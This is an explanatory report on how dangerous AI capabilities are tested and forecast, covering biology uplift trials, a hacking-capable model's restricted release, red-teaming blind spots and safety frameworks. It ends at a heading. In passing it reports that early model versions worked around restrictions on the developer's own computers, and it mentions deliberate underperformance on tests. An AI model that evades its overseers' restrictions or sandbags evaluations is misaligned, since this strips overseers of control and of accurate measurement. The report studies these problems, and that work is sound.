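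The results changed the respondents' estimates of danger only slightly. Of the 65 who answered the second round of the survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Even 0.3 percent is surprisingly low, because the experts in the first survey had said that the risk would be 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team of virologists, and by then it had. This survey had a different panel and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, experts seem to have been much less alarmed by the test result once it arrived than when they considered it in advance.

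### Testing often enough

A laboratory trial is too slow to inform most release decisions. The *METR* post, by one of the trial's co-authors, points out that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and that four new leading models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check how informative the quicker tests are, and relying on those tests in between.

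This could work for a company that can strengthen its safeguards after release if a trial reveals more uplift than expected, but not for one that has let anyone download its model's weights, because it cannot take them back. Companies that set thresholds for biological uplift also need safeguards ready before a trial shows that a model has crossed one, because safeguards can take months to build.

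Developers can also make the quicker tests more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. Tests based on figures chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that are part of everyday laboratory work. The new test covers more of what a model would have to understand to help someone. But it measures the agent alone, so it cannot show whether a novice would ask the right question or follow the answer correctly.

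## Claude Mythos Preview: from coding ability to hacking ability

The novices in the laboratory trial had to turn a model's advice into physical work. Hacking doesn't require physical work, because an AI agent can read a program's code, write an attack and run it, all on a computer. A high programming score should therefore be better evidence that a model can hack than a high virology score is that it can help in a laboratory. Anthropic had to judge how much better this evidence was when it tested a model called Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

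### The restricted release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document on the model's testing, gives hacking ability as the main reason. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, the company offered access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction.

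To break into software, an attacker must find a flaw in the program and then exploit it, which means using the flaw to take control of the program or the computer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could do both in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic engineers with no security training set it to work overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

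### Signs from the previous model

Overseers could have predicted part of this. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that in February the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source software with ordinary tools and no special instructions. Overseers could have correctly concluded from this that its successor would be very good at finding flaws.

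Exploits were harder to predict. In March Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Its success rate at developing exploits on its own was close to zero. A month later Carlini and colleagues published these comparisons:

| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Less serious crashes caused in open-source programs | about 260 | 595 |
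| Complete takeovers of those programs | 0 | 10 |
| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 | 181 |

The Firefox figures make Mythos Preview look more versatile than it was. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, and the test ran without some of the browser's defences. But Mythos Preview still beat earlier models when Anthropic removed those two flaws. It could exploit four flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and only unreliably.

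A less sudden change in the underlying skills can produce a jump like this. An exploit usually takes several steps, and all of them have to work. If there are ten steps and a model gets each one right 60 percent of the time, it will complete all ten in 0.6 percent of attempts. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete all ten in 60 percent of attempts. If the second model directly follows the first, an overseer who counts only finished exploits will see almost none and then many. The near-zero score in March was accurate, but it was poor evidence of how soon a model would have the ability.

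Early signs in training suggested that the new model would be very strong, so Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely on February 24. Anthropic says it still was not aware of the level of risk when it first gave staff access. Some early versions worked around restrictions on the company's own computers. Anthropic's automated tests of behaviour could not properly imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which these incidents happened.

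### By-product or trained skill

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. They attribute its hacking ability to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and say the same improvements that help a model fix flaws also help it exploit them.

A contrary hypothesis, proposed soon after the announcement without inside information, is that Anthropic trained the model directly on attacking and defending software. The argument is that hacking suits reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for success. Open-source programs provide many practice targets, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic already had the equipment for training models to program, and its safety tests for hacking could have doubled as practice. The model's scores also rose most in hacking, substantially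 in programming and less in most other subjects, which is what targeted training would produce.

That pattern is weak evidence, since general progress can also produce sudden jumps in tasks with many steps. The hypothesis contradicts what Anthropic says it did, unless the company meant "explicitly" in a narrow sense. But Anthropic had worked on security skills before. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes its models' hacking skills up to then as by-products, and says that a small team had since trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be better at finding and fixing flaws, while deliberately avoiding advanced exploitation. If some of that work carried over to Mythos Preview, its ability to find flaws was partly trained, even if its ability to exploit them was not.

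A later model provides something closer to an experiment. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that it avoided training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on security tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. ExploitBench, in the last row, tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code.

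| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete takeovers of those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Success rate at exploiting Firefox flaws | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 2 | 99 | 132 |

The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is good evidence that general progress can produce a lot of hacking ability without security training. The evidence is imperfect because Opus 5 learned partly from text written by other models and may have picked up some security skill from it. Still, the rise makes Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview believable.

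The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to explain. Opus 5 set records on several programming tests and found flaws about as often as Mythos 5, yet completed far fewer exploits. Direct training of Mythos 5 could explain this, but so could other differences, such as the models' sizes. An overseer who ranked the two by programming ability would have put them in the wrong order for exploitation. General progress also doesn't always bring much skill at exploitation. Claude Sonnet 5, whose security skills Anthropic also attributed to its general capabilities, completed no exploits on ExploitBench.

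### Why the origin matters

If hacking ability is a by-product, a company that trains a model only to program better will also make it better at hacking, and won't know unless it tests for that. Anthropic routinely ran such tests, but a developer without them could release a model with the same ability by accident.

If the ability comes from direct training, the people who built the practice tasks know they have been teaching the model to hack, though they may still be surprised by how far the skill extends beyond those tasks. Regulators and users don't know this unless the company tells them what it trained for, so they need tests whether or not the ability was trained directly.

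Where the hacking ability came from also affects who will have it next. If it is a by-product of coding ability, a developer cannot easily avoid it without giving up progress in coding. A developer can leave it out if it has to be trained separately, but a rival can add it, perhaps to a weaker model. The contrary hypothesis included a prediction that developers could bring existing open models to a similar level within about a year.

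### Scores near the top of the scale

Anthropic's usual hacking tests were too easy to measure Mythos Preview's ability. One of them, Cybench, is a collection of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. Anthropic used 35 of them and gave the model ten attempts at each, and it succeeded every time. The company concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about leading models.

Evaluators call such a test saturated. In the item response model, an agent whose ability is three points above a task's difficulty succeeds 95 percent of the time, and one five points above succeeds 99 percent. The second agent is much more capable, but their scores are nearly the same. A perfect score therefore establishes a minimum level of ability but doesn't show how far above it the model is.

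Saturation can also hide progress at scores well below 100 percent, because some questions are faulty or ask for the wrong thing. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 67. An overseer who saw only these scores would have called the new model a solid improvement. They would have found it hard to guess that the number of Firefox exploits had also risen from 2 to 181, partly because reproducing a flaw is an earlier and easier step than exploiting it.

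Anthropic measures general ability with its own version of Ho and colleagues' capability index. Most of the benchmarks in it were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score had a wide margin of error. The index showed that Anthropic's progress had sped up, but estimates of the new rate ranged from 1.9 to 4.3 times the old one.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that no public test of exploitation was hard enough when Anthropic announced the model. Two appeared within weeks. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control through 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model did so through any of them in the same setup. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws in a wider range of software, it succeeded 157 times, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Both tests clearly separated the models but came too late for the release decision. Anthropic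 had instead relied on asking the model to find unknown flaws, which also ruled out that it was remembering answers from its training data.

### A forecast from February 2025

A year before the announcement, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) had tried to predict hacking scores from general ability. They used a straight line to predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, from its release date. They then used an S-shaped curve to predict the model's scores on three tests of AI agents, including Cybench and the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, from that rating. This method formalizes the inference from tested to untested abilities, using a rating based on ordinary conversations as the measure of tested ability.

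The researchers made two forecasts for each test. The low one assumed a simple setup with a few standard tools, and the high one used the best publicly reported results.

| Forecast for January 2026 | Simple setup | Best setup |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |

The Cybench forecast was too low. Sonnet 4.5 had already solved 76.5 percent of the challenges by October 2025, although it had ten attempts at each. Mythos Preview solved every challenge it received in April 2026. The forecast was still rising in January, so the three extra months explain part of the difference. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their method might underestimate performance, because it ignored the gains from letting models use more computing power on each problem.

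When they checked the method on older models, its typical error was about 10 percentage points, but that check used reasoning and knowledge tests rather than hacking. The error on Cybench was probably larger. Even so, an overseer who took the forecast seriously in 2025 would have expected general-purpose models to solve more than half of a set of professional-level hacking challenges within a year, which was enough warning to start preparing harder tests. The forecast didn't show whether a model could exploit flaws in real browsers, because competition challenges are a proxy task and a score on them can't go above 100 percent.

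### The UK institute's simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Such challenges test one skill at a time, so the institute had also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The average suggests steady progress, but the number of complete takeovers went from none to three, which probably matters more to someone worried about real attacks.

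The AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulation had no people defending the network and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computer network it had to get through to reach the equipment, so the institute did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. This caution was justified, because within months the institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed the simulation in three of ten attempts.

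In the institute's tests, Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones" in eight of ten attempts, and the institute judged it about as capable as the Mythos models at attacking small, weakly protected networks. These simulations rely on common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so being able to develop difficult exploits helps an attacker less. A model that is clearly behind Mythos 5 at exploitation can therefore be nearly as dangerous to an organisation with poor security.

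### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about exploiting flaws and finding them.

For exploitation, it combined about fifteen security tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone who had extended the trend would have expected this level of ability around November 2026, and so might have had no safeguards ready in April.

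The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 major organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so organisations were searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. One security company claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

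The most informative case is curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model worked better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that its predecessors were too. The new model's practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter, which saves the people who check its reports a lot of time.

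The inference from coding ability worked best for finding flaws, where it was least needed. Models that were good at programming were already good at finding flaws, and anyone could have checked this by trying them. Their ability to exploit flaws grew fastest, and earlier models had hardly shown it at all.

### Misjudgements in both directions

Sceptics had some reason to doubt Anthropic in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to match Mythos Preview on several tests and had been released without catastrophe. Epoch AI attributes much of this apparent match to some evaluators having tested an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and to many of the tests being close to saturated. So the sceptics were often right about the results they cited, but wrong to conclude that the two models were equally good at exploitation.

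Anthropic's demonstrations could mislead people in the other direction. The best-known example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand that together cost just under $20,000, and Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. Anyone who remembers only that an AI found a 27-year-old flaw for $50 will overestimate the model's reliability.

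The failures received less attention. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the software that separates customers in cloud computing, but could not turn it into a working exploit. In an outside test, it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. These results make it harder to believe that the model could break into every system, though they don't contradict its successes.

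Outsiders also had to take much of Anthropic's evidence on trust, because more than 99 percent of the flaws had not yet been fixed and the company could not safely describe them. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi accepted the claims because large technology and security companies were cooperating and a false alarm would quickly have backfired. That is a reasonable argument that the model had a serious ability, but it is little help in judging how large the improvement was.

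These evaluations did not measure public opinion, so it is hard to know how many people overestimated the model. There is better evidence that Anthropic's own staff did, though about research rather than hacking. In the first weeks of use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. If people who work with these models every day can overestimate them after seeing an impressive result, readers of a press announcement probably can too.

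Underestimating the model's ability to exploit flaws would have been worse than overestimating it. If Anthropic had relied on the March result and released the model as usual, attackers could have used it before defenders fixed the flaws. Overestimating the ability mainly delayed useful work by people outside Project Glasswing.

### Later Mythos and Fable models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the next model, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at security tasks, so it did not repeat the large jump in April. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did at least as well as Mythos 5, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the company's security tests.

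Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the newest version scored 76.3 percent on CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks, compared with 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 also beat Mythos 5.1, scoring 67.6 percent with its safeguards off. An overseer can no longer assume that only Mythos models have this level of ability. Security teams can now apply for access to several of these models, whereas in April only selected partners could use one.

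Another reason the Fable models are easy to misjudge is that Fable 5 passes the security requests it detects to the weaker Opus 4.8, although it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. The title of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) could mislead a hasty reader, because the model has those capabilities but its safeguards block them. An evaluator who tests Fable 5's hacking ability with the safeguards on will mostly measure Opus 4.8's. That test is suitable for learning what an ordinary user can do, but not what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, which Anthropic describes as extremely difficult but not impossible.

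## Red-team coverage: abilities that testers do not think to look for

Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's hacking ability because it already suspected the model might be able to hack. Developers may never test for an ability that nobody suspects. They try to guard against this with red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems look for harmful behaviour or abilities before outsiders find them. A red team can try things no benchmark includes, but it can't try everything, and its members' beliefs about the model probably influence what they choose to try.

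### How a mistaken belief survives testing

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each attempt to bring it out works with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5%, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of missing the ability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 0 | 100% |

A team that expects to find the ability might make 100 attempts and would almost certainly succeed. A doubtful team might stop after ten and would probably miss it. A team that is sure the model lacks the ability makes no attempts, so it never sees anything that could change its mind. The cautious user in Gans's model, who never gives a new version the tasks the old one failed, has the same problem.

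Ten failed attempts are weak evidence that an ability is absent. A team that starts with a 10 percent estimate that the system has the ability should lower it to about 6 percent after ten failures, and to less than 0.1 percent after 100. If the team makes no attempts, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. But a report that lists only the abilities the team found will omit this one in all three cases, and a reader may be reassured by the omission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that risks can be high even when a red team has found none.

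Even a team with accurate beliefs should spend some attempts on abilities it considers unlikely. Suppose the team thinks one ability has a 90 percent chance of existing and another has a 10 percent chance, and that each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of revealing the ability it tests for, if that ability exists. If the two are equally harmful, the team should start with the first, but after 86 failed attempts it is more likely to find something by testing for the second. If the second would do ten times as much harm, the team should start there.

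The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it understates the chance of missing an ability when testing is repetitive. If 100 attempts are ten variations on each of ten ideas, and all the variations on an idea work or fail together, the chance of missing the ability is 60 percent rather than 0.6 percent. Rarer behaviour also takes many more attempts to detect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a harm appears in 1 percent of answers, a team needs 299 clean answers to keep the chance of overlooking it below 5 percent. If it appears in 0.1 percent, the team needs almost 3,000.

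### From ordinary users to red teams

The claim that red-teamers' beliefs about a model's abilities limit what they try is largely an inference. Most of the belief experiments studied ordinary users who were predicting answers or deciding whether to rely on a system, not searching for dangerous abilities. Red-teamers have reason to be more suspicious, since many of them know that AI performance is uneven across tasks. They may also be instructed to test for an ability whether or not they expect the model to have it, and developers' and regulators' official lists of dangerous capabilities determine part of what they test in advance.

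If red-teamers reason like ordinary users, they will tend to skip tasks that people find hard. They will also seldom respond to a surprising success in one area by testing a distant one, because each result changes their expectations about only a few other tasks.

Experts' forecasts provide closer evidence. The biosecurity experts who underestimated AI's virology scores, and the forecasters who underestimated AI agents' engineering ability, might well have put off testing for those abilities. But both groups were forecasting, not planning tests, so it remains unproven that such beliefs lead testers to make fewer attempts.

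### What 324 crowdworkers tried

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published an unusually full record of what red-teamers try. The Anthropic researchers hired 324 Americans, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They asked the workers to "make the AI behave badly" in conversation and gave them a short list of example topics, but let them choose their own. The workers made 38,961 attempts on models of three sizes with different safety measures, and considered about 35 percent of the attempts successful.

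About 50 people made roughly 80 percent of the attempts, averaging more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. The interests of those 50 people therefore strongly influenced what the exercise covered.

Reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attempts by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent misconduct such as lying, and bullying. Terrorism, self-harm and child abuse were less common. The label "Other" was also common, so the researchers' list of topics had left out some of what the workers thought of. The researchers also mapped the whole collection, placing attempts with similar content close together. The map showed clusters of attempts to get offensive remarks, a cluster of 916 attempts to get personal information, and small clusters about animal abuse and subtle misinformation.

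Most of the nearly 39,000 red-team attempts tested what a model was willing to say rather than how difficult a task it could do. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to make the models write harmful programs, even though the models had learned partly from computer code. The many attempts at other things did not reduce the chance of missing this ability.

The workers may not have tried harmful code because they doubted that a chatbot could program, but there are other possible reasons. Many of them probably didn't know how to program, and the researchers had presented the model as a conversational assistant. Workers were also paid by the task, which rewarded speed, and some reused one sentence with a few words changed. Ganguli and colleagues thought that experts might have tried harmful code, and that the instructions could have suggested it. They had kept the instructions open to encourage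 creativity.

The researchers' colleagues had also found successful kinds of attack that the crowd had not tried. The gap in coding probably mattered little in 2022, when models were much worse at it. A red team with the same gap would have missed Mythos Preview's most dangerous known ability.

### Differences between teams

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared this exercise with five others and reviewed 104 research papers. The exercises had little in common. Some had a specific aim, such as finding risks to national security, while others looked for any harmful behaviour, and the teams worked under different conditions.

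| Team | Resources | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers or visitors to an event | Often 30 to 50 minutes per task | Concentrated on harms that were easy to produce |
| Invited experts | Fewer limits on time, and sometimes a model without safeguards | Explored different risks in more detail |
| Language models | Limited mainly by prompts and computing power | Found mostly the kinds of offence that their automatic judges had learned to recognise |

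The reviewers warn that crowds may leave more complicated risks completely untested. For example, a crowd could make thousands of attempts without finding a dangerous ability that takes hours of skilled work to bring out.

Readers often couldn't tell from the reports on the six exercises what the teams had covered. Only three shared specific examples of harmful behaviour, and only one released all the attempts. The reviewers recommend that teams report any significant area they knowingly left untested. This would stop readers from mistaking an untested area for one where the team found no problems, although a team can't list an area that none of its members thought of.

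The 104 research papers were also lopsided. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that the reviewers considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data. Both comparisons may miss tests that companies ran but did not publish.

### The effect of instructions

Ganguli and colleagues were unsure how specific their instructions should be. Feffer, Qian and colleagues have since tested how much instructions matter (*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 2026). They took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. Another copy of that model then followed the 45 versions to attack five models, making 22,500 attempts in all.

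Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7 percent, against 14.4 percent without them) and less often when they defined the harm (15.1 percent, against 18.7 percent without a definition). There were only five original sets of instructions, so other differences between the sets could explain part of these gaps. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31).

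More detailed instructions did not always help. When they named a specific, severe physical harm, the success rate against the largest of the five models fell from 13.9 to 5.3 percent. The researchers attribute the drop to the model's refusals. A red team that counted only successes might mistake those refusals for a lack of ability.

The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how wide a range they covered. Examples may raise the success rate by giving the attacker something to copy, and the attacker may then explore less. The attackers were AI systems, and people might respond differently to the same instructions.

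*STAR* (2024) describes a way to spread testers' attempts more evenly across topics, in which a program fills in a template with different combinations of, for example, a type of harm and a social group. This works only for categories that somebody has listed, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points out that the definition of a risk reflects the priorities of whoever decides what to test.

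### Knowing what to try and recognising success

Expertise can help testers think of things to try. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, whom many people there regard as inferior to graduates of Seoul universities. The participants used their experience of discrimination to find biased answers. The experiment had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that other people would have missed these answers. But Kim and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked.

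Testers also have to recognise when an attempt has succeeded. Kim and colleagues cite another experiment in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether their workers could tell a useful answer about chemistry or weapons from a useless one. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of bringing out an ability, but the tester recognises it only half the time, the chance of missing it after 100 attempts rises from 0.6 to 8 percent.

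Skilled testers can also raise the chance that each attempt works. A single expert campaign that would bring out an ability 90 percent of the time is about as likely to find it as 45 ordinary attempts with a 5 percent chance each. Kaur adds that a high success rate helps an overseer tell unsafe models from safe ones only if the procedure rarely succeeds against safe models.

Few people have all the knowledge red-teaming requires. According to *Organization Matters* (2025), manual red-teaming takes both knowledge of the subject and an understanding of how to probe an AI model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most company red-teamers have limited knowledge of law, history, ethics, language and culture. A company can hire experts to fill these gaps, but only in the areas it thinks to test.

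### Automated Capability Discovery

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, handed the job of thinking up tests to a language model. In their method, a model called the scientist explores what another model, the subject, can do. The two can be copies of the same model. Each round has five steps:

1. The scientist receives a random selection of tasks from an archive, which at first contains only trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
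2. It proposes a new type of task and writes a program with instructions, several specific examples and a way to score the answers. It then checks for errors and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is new in an interesting way.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The program scores answers that are simply right or wrong, and a language model judges the rest.
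5. The task goes into the archive, recorded as an ability if the subject consistently succeeded or as a weakness if it consistently failed.

After thousands of rounds, software groups similar tasks into clusters, and the scientist writes a report on the subject's strengths and weaknesses.

Lu and colleagues first used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in both roles. In 5,000 rounds it produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, including puzzles, programming, law and creative writing. The total includes failures and many tasks overlap, so it is not a count of separate abilities. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. A tester who judged difficulty by what people find hard might not have tried either task.

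People then checked the results and judged 92.2 percent of the tasks to be clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers agreed fairly well with the automatic ones, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. This score combines the share of automatic passes that people also passed with the share of people's passes that the automatic scoring also passed. The automatic scoring was slightly too generous, so it would sometimes report an ability that the model lacked. It was also less reliable on very difficult tasks, where an unexpected ability might matter most.

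### The scientist's blind spots

Lu and colleagues tested how much the results depended on the scientist by replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and keeping GPT-4o as the subject. Claude produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters. These covered most of the areas GPT-4o had explored and added others, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echolocation. GPT-4o had not tested itself in these added areas, although it could do some of the tasks.

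Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist produced similar sets of tasks. Lu and colleagues regard this as a strength because it gives each subject a stable "signature". But it also suggests that rerunning the same scientist will not reveal the abilities it overlooks. The researchers recommend using several different scientists, which should help, though models trained on much the same text may also overlook the same things.

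GPT-4o was still finding new tasks when the researchers stopped. About 20 percent of its last proposals passed the novelty test, compared with an average of 27 percent over the whole run. The experiment covered only text tasks that take a single reply, so it could not have revealed an ability like taking over a computer network in 32 steps.

Other automated methods try to make good use of a limited number of tests. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025), a language model divides a subject into narrower abilities, and a program chooses which to test next based on the results so far. This can save money, but it misses any ability that the language model didn't list. *ProbeLLM* (2026) warns that many automated methods also rely on unchecked questions written by models.

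### Estimating what remains unseen

Ecologists face a similar problem with species they have missed. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a formula from 1953, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. If 1,000 test sessions reveal 40 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about 4 percent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this idea to the situations an AI system will meet in use. It also counts situations that evaluators have tested too few times, and can give more weight to those with worse consequences.

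A developer who checks such an estimate after every session and stops at the first good number may, by luck, stop too early. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which they identified 538 kinds of failure. At first, the chance that the next session would reveal a new kind was about 15 percent. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish with 95 percent confidence that this chance had fallen below 10 percent.

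The result depends on how finely the evaluator divides failures into kinds, so merging similar categories would lower the estimate without making the agents any safer. The limit also treats all failures as equally serious, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a rare but catastrophic one could go unnoticed. An evaluator could count abilities in the same way, but the estimate would apply only to abilities that the sampled tasks could reveal. For Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers, the estimate would have measured how likely the next attempt was to find something new, but it would not have covered harmful code, because nobody was trying to produce any.

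Testers can rely less on their imagination by taking tasks from real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used real conversations to simulate how people would use a new model (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They then looked for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimated how common they would be. These estimates predicted misbehaviour after release better than estimates from conversations chosen to be adversarial.

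But past users also had beliefs about what AI could do, and they were talking to older models. If those models were bad at writing exploits, few users will have kept asking for them, so their conversations will contain few requests that could reveal the ability in a new model. A red team can partly make up for this by reserving some attempts for tasks it expects the model to fail. It can also report how many attempts it made in each area on its list, including areas where it made none.

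## How developers and regulators choose which dangerous capabilities to test

Red teams usually start with an existing list of dangerous capabilities to look for. Most of these lists are in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which companies describe how they will manage the risks of their most capable models. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Regulators have begun to require similar documents.

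Overseers who write and apply such a framework have to guess at untested abilities three times. They decide which abilities a model could plausibly have and which of those could cause severe harm. They decide which new models might have reached a dangerous level. They decide whether the results of quick tests justify running slower, more expensive tests.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a rule for each of these decisions. It covers three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI adds a capability to this list if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

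- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could do the same thing, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

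Each tracked capability has a "High" threshold, which triggers safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which triggers them during development.

The first two criteria can keep a dangerous ability off the list, either because OpenAI's experts wrongly consider it implausible or because nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI partly makes up for this with five "Research Categories", which include deliberate underperformance on tests and the ability to survive and replicate without human help. The company works on threat models and tests for these but doesn't promise to measure them before every release.

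The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. A model fine-tuned from one that was below the High threshold normally needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have risen significantly. This saves a lot of repeated work, but it relies on someone noticing when capabilities have risen.

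For the models it covers, OpenAI first runs automated tests on proxy tasks, which are safer or cheaper to test than the ability that matters. If the scores stay below levels set in advance, the company's Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model has not reached the threshold and recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. Low scores on a poor proxy can therefore lead the group to skip the deep dive that would have revealed the problem.

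### Persuasion

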